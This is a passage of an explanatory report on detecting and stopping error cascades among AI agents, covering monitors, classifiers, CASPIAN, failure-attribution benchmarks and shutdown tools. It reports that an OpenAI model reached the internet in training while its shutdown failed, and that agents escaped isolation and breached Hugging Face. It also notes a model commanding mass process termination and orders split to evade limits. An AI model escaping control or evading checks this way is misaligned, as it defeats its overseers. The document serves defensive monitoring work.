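A smaller comparison of model orders suggests that passing work along helps. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it wrote last, after the other two models. The choice of final model mattered about as much, since chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27.

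### Why the results differ

Errors took over almost every team in one study, shrank in another and usually did little damage in a third. The clearest difference between the studies is whether later agents could find out that a claim was false. In the study by Jamshidi and colleagues, agents wrote about well-known subjects, so a later model could recognise a mistake about DNA from its training. Yu and colleagues planted an error in one agent's input, but the other agents' inputs didn't contain it. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the agents had little information to check a notice about their own project's data source against.

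The three studies can be interpreted as having very different recovery rates (δ) in the model, although only Xie and colleagues estimated δ. Two of the studies also found that an error usually stays small if it starts with one minor agent, but not if it starts where every agent reads it, which fits this interpretation.

If a shop's stock figure of 240 bottles of olive oil becomes an order for 240 cases, the agents that handle the order next are poorly placed to catch the error. The supplier's agent has no information about how much oil the shop needs, and the payment agent can check only that the payment matches the confirmation. Adding more agents like these would add steps without adding any correction. Sending the original stock figure with the order would let each agent compare the two quantities and give it a chance to catch the error.

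### From small teams to companies

All three studies used small teams in which the researchers controlled every agent and could read every message. When agents belong to different companies, nobody has a complete map of which agents read whose messages, so nobody can calculate the spectral radius. Jenkins and colleagues report expert opinions, rather than measurements, from a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026. They recommend that developers analyse cascades between dependent agents before release, but expect that the number of interacting parts may exceed what a human analyst can reason about.

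Network size alone makes it risky to extrapolate from these numbers. A network in which one supplier exchanges messages in both directions with 3,000 shops has a spectral radius of about 55. With a recovery rate of 0.3, an error would grow even if each message passed it on only 1% of the time, since 0.01 × 55 is 0.55, which is more than 0.3. However, most mistakes in one shop's order never reach the other shops, so the network that matters for a given error may be much smaller than the supplier's customer list, and an experiment with five agents can't show which network applies.

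An agent in these studies has recovered once it stops repeating a claim, but the retailer still has to get its money back and have the truck turned round, and some actions are never reversed. The agents also worked in orderly rounds, whereas companies may confirm an order within seconds and reconcile their payments overnight.

Companies have protections that the laboratory teams lacked, including credit limits, contracts, stock checks and staff who might question a small shop's order for 2,880 bottles. The experiments could therefore overstate the danger as easily as understate it. The best evidence of how failures spread between companies still comes from failures in older networks, such as the 2003 blackout and several market crashes.

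A retailer and a supplier could measure how often errors spread between their systems. They could agree to send test orders with a wrong quantity through copies of those systems that can't move money or goods, then count how many reach the payment and truck-booking steps. If 18 of 20 did, both companies would know that their agents rarely correct this kind of error.

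## Noticing a failure in time

The agents that handled the olive oil order after it went out could not tell that it was wrong, so someone or something else has to catch the error. A monitor has 40 seconds before the supplier confirms the order, five minutes before the payment and half an hour before the truck booking.

### Four kinds of monitor

A fixed rule compares a field in the record with a limit set in advance. The rule "Flag any order above $5,000" catches the olive oil order almost instantly, and the buyer who gets the alert knows exactly why. But the rule misses any mistake that stays within the limit.

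Statistical anomaly detection computes the limit from past records. If the shop's earlier olive oil orders averaged 20 cases, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary) of 4, then 240 cases is 55 standard deviations above the average. Three is a common threshold for an alert. Nobody has to set a limit for olive oil in advance, but the software needs a history, so it can't help with a product the shop has never bought. It can also stop flagging a mistake that keeps happening. If the agent orders 240 cases every week and nobody objects, the average will be close to 240 within a few months.

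An AI monitor can read the trace and judge whether the steps make sense together. It could compare "240 bottles needed" in the stock report with "case of 12" in the catalogue and flag the order without any rule or history. This usually takes seconds, and the answer may vary from one reading to the next. If the monitor runs on the same model as the purchasing agent, it may misread the catalogue in the same way.

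Some failures become obvious only when a monitor compares several agents. If a catalogue change misleads hundreds of shops at once, each shop's monitor has only one odd order to judge. The software firm that runs the agents could see several hundred odd orders for the same product within an hour, which is much stronger evidence that something is wrong.

### Holding an action or reading about it afterwards

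A monitor can check an action before it runs, as the Aegis gateway does with tool calls, or read the record afterward. Checking first can stop the order for 240 cases from reaching the supplier, but harmless calls have to wait too. If a second model needs two seconds per check, a job with 40 tool calls takes 80 seconds longer. The retailer also has to decide whether to let calls through unchecked when the monitor breaks down or stop all buying until someone repairs it.

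A monitor that reads the record after the agent acts doesn't slow the agent and can wait for more evidence. But it can't prevent the action it has just read about, only later ones.

Most companies could use both. If the retailer holds only orders and payments, perhaps two calls in 40, each job takes four seconds longer, and a monitor can check the other 38 afterwards. Partnership on AI recommends layers of this kind, with checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. A check during an action suits long outputs but is of little use for an order, which goes out in an instant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic that scores a model's answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway.

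### The time budget

An alert prevents the next irreversible step only if there is enough time left to act on it:

detection + decision + stopping < time until the next irreversible step

Here, detection means the detection delay, decision means the time needed to work out whether the alert is real, and stopping means the time needed to block the next step.

Suppose alerts about unusual orders go into a queue, and a buyer gets to each one after 20 minutes. She opens the olive oil alert at 9:20, takes two minutes to compare the order with the stock report and another minute to block the scheduling agent. That stops the agent at 9:23, seven minutes before it would have booked the truck, but the payment went out at 9:05, so she has to ask for a refund.

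Here is how other checks would do, with invented but plausible times.

| Check | Next step blocked at | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that holds the order | Before 9:00:00 | The order and everything after it |
| A second model that reads the record and withdraws the order automatically | 9:00:30 | The confirmation, payment and truck |
| A buyer who gets the alert on her phone | 9:04 | The payment and truck |
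| A 20-minute review queue | 9:23 | The truck |
| A review at the end of the day | After 5 p.m. | None of these steps |

The retailer should plan for the longest wait it normally sees in the queue, because a wait that averages 20 minutes will sometimes last 35, and by then the scheduling agent will have booked the truck.

Stopping an AI system can take much longer than detecting its failure. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the open internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours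 after the flag. A working shutdown could have saved more than two hours, compared with the seven or eight minutes that a monitor twice as fast would have saved.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the software firm's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A second check then examines every flagged call, keeping 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

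| | Faulty calls | Harmless calls | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 10 | 199,990 | – |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the second check | about 8 | about 20 | 29% |

The monitor correctly passes 99.5% of harmless calls, but 99% of its alerts are false because harmless calls outnumber faulty ones by 20,000 to one. At the 1.2% false-positive rate from the Aegis test, the firm would get about 2,400 false alerts a day.

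False alarms also use up the time budget. Three people who each spend two minutes per alert can clear 720 alerts in an eight-hour day. If about 1,000 arrive that day, nearly 300 are still waiting at the end of it, and the team would need more than three extra hours to reach the last one.

The second check cuts the day's alerts from about 1,000 to 28, which one person could clear in an hour. But it misses one more faulty call, so the two checks together catch 81% of failures instead of 90%. If the second check takes 30 seconds per alert, the retailer would have had hardly any of its 40 seconds left to withdraw the order.

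The second check must remove nearly all the false alerts, and it can do that only if it uses different evidence from the first. If both checks use order size, a large but legitimate Christmas order will trigger both. A second check that kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2% would leave 200 a day.

### Cheap checks first

Two-stage checking can save a lot of computing as well as staff time. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version needed 23.7% more computing, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new version would add roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

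Cunningham and colleagues first built a more accurate classifier that reads each answer together with the question, but it used 50% more compute than the previous system. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of it. The smaller classifier screened all conversations and passed on about 10% of them. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because a flag led only to a check by the larger classifier, not to a refusal.

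The small classifier still uses most of the compute because it has to process every conversation. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the small one uses a third of that, the pair averages about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per conversation, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that total.

The researchers replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model produces long lists of numbers internally as it writes, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the content is harmful. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds very little computation. For one publicly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

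The probe passed 5.5% of traffic on to the large classifier, which reduces the compute to about 0.055 units. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, the same reduction the researchers report. For the conversations the probe passes on, the system combines its score with the large classifier's. A two-stage check needs stages that make different mistakes, and the probe's mistakes differed from the large classifier's more often than the small classifier's did.

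The improvement in false alarms is smaller than it first appears. In a month of running in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the previous generation flagged only 0.073% in the paper's own comparison, which makes the drop about a third. The reduction in computing is more convincing. The new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation, and 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

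It's not clear that a retailer could get near 1%. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous content in conversations, and a probe can often recognise it from the text alone. An order for 240 cases looks normal unless the monitor has the stock figure. If a lightweight first check can't tell good orders from bad ones, it has to pass on far more than 5.5% of orders, and most of the saving disappears. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

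### Choosing what to watch

The firm can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer calls. If 5,000 of the 200,000 daily calls spend money and the monitor checks only those, it raises about 25 false alerts a day without any second check. The monitor will miss any faulty call among the other 195,000, so the firm has to choose carefully which calls to check.

Srikumar and Nguyen complain that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently drive this choice. Partnership on AI's three factors (stakes, reversibility and affordances) offer a way to base it on risk. Partnership on AI applies them to agents that act autonomously over several steps and gives examples of each factor.

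| Factor | More need for real-time detection | Less need |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive data, legal liability, effects on health or safety, changes to critical code | Summaries, scheduling, website text |
| Reversibility | Payments, deletions, sent messages | Work in a test environment, and actions through another company's software if they can still be undone |
| Affordances | Choosing and combining tools freely, memory that lasts between sessions, extended planning | Fixed tools and workflows, no lasting memory |

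The payment agent clearly needs watching, because it sends money to other companies. The scheduling agent appears to need much less. The purchasing agent is harder to classify, because its order goes through the supplier's software and the retailer can undo it only under certain conditions. For the olive oil, those conditions changed after 40 seconds. A company that sorts its agents' actions this way should record how long each action stays reversible, since the time budget depends on it.

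The factors are less useful for finding where a mistake begins. The agent's mistake began when it misread the catalogue, but a catalogue lookup would get little attention because it is low-stakes and changes nothing. Missing the mistake there is acceptable if a monitor later holds the payment and has the catalogue text and stock figure it needs to judge it. The retailer should therefore keep full records of low-risk steps, even if nobody watches them live.

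Partnership on AI doesn't say how to weigh the factors against each other. A company has to decide for itself whether an agent with high stakes and easily reversible actions needs more monitoring than one with low stakes and irreversible actions.

### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Many safety controls check one action at a time, which was part of the problem. A series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved, such as five orders of 48 cases placed to stay under a spending limit.

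OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that every miss was of low severity, but it gives no percentages.

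One of those misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. A low severity rating is reasonable for what happened, but it would be less reassuring if the command had worked. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so some failures may not have recurred.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a broader system in more detail. Probes check every word fragment a model produces and pass suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators that use progressively more compute. These examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish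 within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This last rule is good because it limits decision time. The retailer could copy it by holding any flagged payment until a buyer clears it, so that an unanswered alert delays the payment instead of letting it through.

These times would be far too long for the retailer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. The 30 minutes also start only when the monitoring system flags the activity. If the system takes an hour to do that, detection could take up to 90 minutes even though OpenAI has met its target.

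OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, but had not covered all training and use that involved tools. The August rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they also cover all other use that involves tools.

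OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so the total amount of computing used for monitoring is unknown. The 20% figure is much higher than Anthropic's 1%. The two systems do different jobs, but the gap suggests that following an agent through a long task takes much more computing than screening conversations for one kind of content.

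In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system's layers: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Business Today reports that the system now covers all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of frontier models, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI also replayed its records of the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left enough time even for an hour of checking and a slow shutdown. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what had gone wrong, so the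 replay is weaker evidence about the next incident than the 15-minute alert in September.

Neither the July nor the August post gives the number of alerts or the share that were false, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff receive 28 alerts a day or 1,000. A 30-minute deadline is much easier to meet with 28.

### CASPIAN

Most of these monitors follow one agent or one run. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, present a program that looks for the spread of a failure among several agents while it is happening. It works roughly like this:

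1. After each turn, the program estimates how strongly each agent influenced each of the others through messages, shared memory, tools and the execution of actions. One agent influences another, in this sense, if its activity helps predict what the other does next, beyond what the other's own history predicts.
2. It combines the estimates into a matrix and computes the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. They measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence.
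3. It starts watching closely if λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ have both grown and the ratio R = λ₂/λ₁ has risen. Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a rising R as a sign that separate routes of influence are starting to reinforce each other.
4. It raises an alarm at once if R has also jumped suddenly or the influence has spread over several channels, provided that at least one path between agents is strong along its whole length. Otherwise it looks for the same signs over a period of 1/(1 − R) turns, rounded up, and raises an alarm if they persist.

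For example, if λ₁ rises from 2 to 2.4 and λ₂ from 0.5 to 1.2, R doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The program then starts monitoring, and the confirmation period for a slower cascade is two turns.

This method doesn't require an estimate of how readily agents accept one another's claims, unlike the growth condition for errors. But the published test for a sudden jump seems redundant. It checks whether the relative change in R is larger than the absolute change. Because R is normally below 1, this is true whenever R rises, and step 3 already requires R to rise. The researchers report that adding the test helped slightly, so their program may differ from the published formula.

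CASPIAN was tested on 727 scenarios from two existing collections, 558 with a planted attack and 169 harmless. Each scenario ran on four frameworks for building teams of agents, which gave 2,908 traces, mostly with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. The tests also compared CASPIAN with other monitors. The results below are for the AutoGen framework, with each monitor set to raise false alarms in 5% of harmless runs.

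| Monitor | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical check for surprising text | 13% | 8% |
| Best filter for harmful messages | 36% | 25% |
| Second model, reads one turn | 41% | 22% |
| Second model, reads the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Second model, reads the whole trace afterwards | 71% | – |
| Best earlier monitor of links between agents | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

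A second model caught far more when it could read more of the trace, which supports OpenAI's decision to monitor whole sequences. The statistical check did poorly, but it looks for unusual wording. A check on unusual quantities would have caught the olive oil easily, so the poor result is only weak evidence against statistical checks in general.

Venkatesh and colleagues designed CASPIAN and ran the comparison themselves. They also tested planted attacks rather than ordinary mistakes. A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a busy company. If the software firm's 200,000 daily tool calls belong to 10,000 separate jobs, that rate would produce about 500 false alarms a day. The harmless scenarios produced 676 traces, too few to measure a rate as low as the 0.05% that Anthropic reports.

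An alarm "within five turns" may also be too late. The olive oil passes through four steps, from the order to the truck, so a monitor could raise the alarm after the truck is booked, and its alarm would still count as early.

CASPIAN also needs records of all four channels. Averaged over all the tests, it caught 79% of attacks with full records and 61% with only the messages between agents. A retailer and a supplier usually have only the messages they exchange and their own internal records, so they could probably expect a result closer to the lower figure.

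A one-way chain such as the olive oil order may be especially difficult for CASPIAN. Before computing λ₁ and λ₂, the program divides each link's strength by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the receiver's total incoming influence. In a chain, both totals consist of that single link, so the result is about 1 whether the influence is weak or strong. The researchers describe the four frameworks they tested as hub-and-spoke, hierarchical, role-specialised and decentralised, so their tests don't settle whether CASPIAN would work on a plain chain.

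When CASPIAN raises an alarm, it also names the agent where the attack probably started. In tests on three of the frameworks, it named the right one in 73% to 86% of successful attacks. It also tries to identify the agent that amplified the attack most and the one that passed it on to the rest of the team, but it got all three agents right in only 33% to 51% of cases.

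## Finding the source of a failure and stopping it

An alert about the olive oil truck doesn't show which agent to pause. The scheduling agent booked the truck, but the mistake came from the purchasing agent. Failure attribution means identifying the component and step responsible for a failure. Researchers call that step the decisive step but disagree about what makes a step decisive.

### The first mistake or the missed correction

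Suppose the retailer also has a checking agent that compares every order with the stock report. This agent checks the olive oil order at 9:00:20, while the retailer can still withdraw it, but misses the purchasing agent's mistake and lets the order through.

Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs published in May 2025, and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) both define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, if the later steps had adjusted to it. Correcting either the order or the check would have done that, so the decisive error is the order, which came first, at 9:00:00.

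Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake isn't decisive if a later component meant to catch it still can. In their example, an agent makes up a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, so the verifier's step is decisive. By this definition, the decisive step is the check at 9:00:20.

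Without the checking agent, both definitions seem to make the order decisive, because neither the supplier's agent nor the payment agent is supposed to compare the order with the shop's needs. But the formal version of the second definition requires every possible continuation of the run to fail, and the retailer could have withdrawn the order until 9:00:40. Read literally, that version makes the supplier's confirmation decisive, although the supplier's agent did nothing wrong.

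To stop a cascade, it helps more to know which agent made the first mistake than which agent failed to catch it. Pausing the checking agent would remove the only check and leave the source of the errors running. The missed correction matters more once the cascade has stopped, because a checker that missed this mistake will probably miss other agents' mistakes too.

### Failures without a decisive step

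Many failures have no single step that caused them. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed runs in which agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They replayed each agent's changes to the database and checked after each one whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained a change that made the right result impossible. In the others, the agent stopped with the task unfinished.

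For those runs, the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end by construction. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of the test sets. On failures with a verified decisive step, the rule does little better than chance. It scores 12% on the longer runs in Who&When, compared with 8.8% for the best method in the original study. Published scores are hard to interpret without comparing them with a rule like this.

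The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step also depends heavily on the task. With the same model, it was 36.4% on the airline tasks and 2.3% on the shop tasks. The olive oil failure is easier to trace because a single action caused it. If the agent had forgotten to order oil, there would be no faulty order to find.

### Who&When, MP-Bench and TraceElephant

Who&When contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The original study tested three ways for language models to find both: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

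*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) attributes such low scores to the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they considered a cause of failure. They also explained why, and what the agent should have done instead. The experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

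In and colleagues asked language models several times and found that the answers matched different experts' views well. They rank steps by how many experts marked them, which gives developers a sensible order for repairs. But an operator who has to pause one agent still needs a single answer.

Chen and colleagues found that missing evidence was another reason for the low scores. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the log. In April 2026, they published TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with complete inputs, outputs and tool records. They then removed parts of the record to see how much less accurately GPT-4o diagnosed the failures.

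| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| No metadata (such as the agents' prompts and tools) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 54% | 17% |

The last row is close to the original Who&When results. It also fits the olive oil order, where the cause of the mistake was in an input.

Even the top row is somewhat optimistic, because the diagnosing model also received the task's correct answer or test result. Without it, accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Early mistakes, which have the most time to spread, were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. The method located 52% of that system's decisive steps when they fell in the last third of a run, but only 8% when they fell in the first third.

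### Testing a suspected step by replay

A replay can test whether a suspected step made a difference. Researchers call this a counterfactual test, because it shows what might have happened if the step had gone differently. Chen and colleagues did it as follows:

1. A model reads the trace and proposes up to three suspects, with a description of what each step should have produced.
2. Software reruns the task and, at the suspected step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake.
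3. The software watches the next three steps to see whether the expected behaviour appears and the old error stays away.

This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs out of 220. Agent accuracy rose only slightly, from 65.9% to 66.7%. Chen and colleagues stop each rerun after three steps because longer reruns drift for reasons unrelated to the correction. A successful test therefore shows that the correction helped within those steps, but not that the whole task would have succeeded.

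The retailer could disconnect the ordering tool, replay the morning's events up to the order, change "240 cases" to "20 cases", and check whether the right payment and truck follow. But it has no record of how the supplier would have answered an order for 20 cases, so it has to simulate the supplier, and the result can only be as reliable as that simulation.

Researchers also use replay to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* replayed the start of successful runs exactly and then planted errors, which produced 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the planted errors that turned a success into a failure. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures from replay and planted errors, and the model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Who&When.

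### What newer models and methods add

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Who&When. These models found the right step in 42.9% to 52.4% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25.0% to 39.3% of the long ones, which average 29. They named the right agent in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases. There were only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the ranking of the models means little. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on the long runs by just one run.

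The same study suggests that a model's answer can omit information that the model has computed. When asked, a small Qwen model located at most 14.3% of the decisive steps in the short runs. A linear probe on the model's internal numbers located 47.6%. But the researchers had to train the probe on failures that people had already labelled, and few companies have these.

Two methods from October 2026 follow how each step used earlier information. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) maps these connections and traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards. Using the model GLM-5.2, it correctly identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the 184 Who&When logs and the faulty step in 52.7%. The same model scored 62.5% and 17.9% when it read each whole log without DeFA.

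DeFA's advantage in step accuracy is smaller than that gain suggests. If answers one step off also count as correct, the simple method rises from 17.9% to 46.7%, while DeFA rises only to 57.1%. The model often chose a step next to the right one, perhaps partly because it miscounted.

BLADE, the method from Guo and colleagues, checks whether a step that relies on an earlier one used its information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. This check suits the olive oil order, where a correct catalogue line became a wrong quantity. Across five sets with 1,228 failed runs, BLADE averaged 66.8% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 57.6% in identifying the step. On Who&When, it found the right step in 54.0% of short runs and 31.0% of long ones. BLADE uses Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers. Given only the whole log, Jev found the right step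 in 50.0% of the short runs, so BLADE's extra checks added only four points there.

Scores on planted errors are much higher. The same simple method with GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of the decisive steps in 300 runs from Who&When Pro. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and their labels are less open to dispute, so a company's own results will probably be closer to those from Who&When. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

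### Pausing needs the agent, repair needs the step

Identifying the right agent 70% of the time is useful to a retailer that only needs to pause it. But in the other 30% of cases, the retailer would pause the wrong agent and might think the problem is solved while the real source keeps ordering. A repair requires finding the right step, which the methods miss in roughly half of short runs and most long ones. A wrong guess is less dangerous in a repair, because an engineer can replay the run with the repaired version before it handles real orders.

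All these benchmarks consist of finished runs that researchers know have failed. During a cascade, the run is still going and nobody has the correct answer to compare it with, so accuracy will probably be lower. Speed is less of a problem. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists seven methods that took between 0.2 and 24 seconds per run, so any one of them could finish in the 40 seconds before the supplier's confirmation.

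In a short chain, the retailer can act before it identifies the source. It can follow the trace forward from the suspicious order, hold the payment and the truck, and pause its purchasing agent.

### Pausing, revoking and circuit breakers

Pausing an agent means the software running it stops giving it turns. The command has to work from outside the agent, because a message asking it to stop is only more text for the model to interpret. A pause should also keep the agent's memory and current context, which a forced shutdown might destroy along with the evidence. A pause doesn't recall requests already sent or stop programs the agent left behind, such as a task in the computer's scheduler.

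Revoking the agent's credentials, the keys or signed tokens that other systems accept as proof of its authority, stops some actions that a pause misses. For example, a program the agent left running can't place an order with a key that the supplier rejects. But revocation may take effect late. Suppose the payment agent's token is valid for an hour, and the bank checks only the signature and expiry time. If the retailer revokes the token at 9:03, the payment still goes through at 9:05. The retailer can shorten this delay by using tokens that expire after a minute or two, and the bank can shorten it by checking every payment with the retailer's server.

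Each agent also needs its own credentials. If all the retailer's agents share one account, revoking that account's key stops new faulty orders but locks out the agent that could cancel the ones already placed.

A software circuit breaker can stop a failure from spreading before anyone finds its source. It normally lets requests pass from a program to a service, but after a set number of failures, say five in a minute, it opens and blocks all requests. After a pause, it lets one test request through and closes again if that request succeeds. This works well against the retry storms that can overload a supplier's order system.

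An ordinary circuit breaker would not open for the olive oil order, because every request succeeded. The retailer needs one that opens on a different signal, such as more than $10,000 of orders in an hour. That would block the single order for $23,040. If the agent split it into five orders of $4,608, the breaker would let two through and block the third, which would have brought the total to $13,824. Stock exchanges halt trading on a similar principle. The limit has to suit the business, because a manager will soon switch off a breaker that opens every December.

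### Rollback and compensating actions

Rollback restores a system to an earlier saved state. It suits files, settings and databases that one company controls. For instance, the retailer could use it to remove a false note from an agent's memory before other agents read it.

Rollback also erases every other change made since the save. If the retailer restores its whole database at 9:40 to its 8:59 state, it loses the records of 41 minutes of sales. It also loses its record of the olive oil order while the supplier still has one, so the shop gets a delivery it doesn't expect. Engineers avoid some of this loss by saving state before each risky step and reversing only the changes that belong to one trace.

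Once an action has reached someone outside the company, the retailer needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. For the olive oil, that means cancelling the truck, requesting a refund and asking the supplier to cancel the order. Engineers often define these actions in advance, one for each step, and run them in reverse order. A trace lists the steps to reverse, so if a link is missing, the retailer might not cancel the truck.

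Compensation rarely restores the original position. The haulier may charge a fee, and the supplier may refuse to cancel. A compensating action can also fail halfway. The software will then try again, so each request needs an identifier to prevent the same payment from being refunded twice. Some actions cannot be compensated for. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer can apologise and ask the stranger to delete it, but the stranger has still seen it.

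### The cost of stopping wrongly

A false alarm does more harm when it stops an AI system's work. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that reads a model's internal numbers. When they set it to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts were genuine if one run in 20 failed, but only 6% if one in 100 did. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace the reviewers.

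Even an alarm that is usually wrong can justify a cheap stop. If p is the chance that the alarm is genuine, L the loss that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a healthy process, then stopping pays if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose returning the surplus oil would cost $3,000. With p at 6%, a stop prevents an expected loss of $180. Holding the order for ten minutes while a buyer looks at it might cost $5, or $4.70 after allowing for the small chance that the alarm is genuine, so the hold is worthwhile. Pausing the purchasing agent for a day might leave shelves empty and cost $400, or $376 by the same calculation, which is more than the $180 it would save. If a second check raises p to 25%, the expected loss rises to $750 and the adjusted cost of the day's pause falls to $300, so the longer pause is worthwhile too.

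The retailer should therefore start by pausing only what it must to prevent the next irreversible step, and extend the pause as the evidence improves. The software firm behind the agent has more reason to hesitate, because pausing it at all 3,000 shops over a false alarm would disrupt far more business. But waiting could also do more harm if a catalogue change has caused errors at hundreds of those shops.

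### Halting one side of a shared process

The retailer can stop its own three agents but not the supplier's. If it pauses the payment agent at 9:04, the supplier will already have confirmed the order and may be loading 240 cases onto pallets. The supplier's software might send reminders that nobody answers, put the shop's other deliveries on hold, or ship the oil on credit.

Pausing the source can even block the correction. If the supplier's staff ask whether the shop really wants 2,880 bottles, the question may go to the purchasing agent, which can't answer while it is paused. A paused agent may also be holding something that other agents need. If it has reserved most of the week's budget for olive oil, the agent that buys milk has to wait.

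The companies could agree on a stop message that carries the trace identifier. The supplier would hold every step under that identifier, confirm the hold, and leave the shop's other orders alone. Holding is better than cancelling at this stage because the alarm may be false. The message needs a signature, or a competitor could forge one to halt the shop's deliveries. The contract should also settle who pays for an unnecessary hold.

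Both companies also need to test the stop before they rely on it, because it may fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. Sending a dummy order once a month and stopping it halfway would show whether the stop holds both the payment and the truck.

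## Early detection in trading, power grids and cloud services

Few companies have had to stop a chain of AI agents, but operators of markets, power grids and cloud services have dealt with fast-spreading failures for decades. Four of these failures have timelines from official investigators or the company involved. Times are local to each event.

| Failure | Records | First sign | Time until someone noticed | What ended the spread |
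|---|---|---|---|---|
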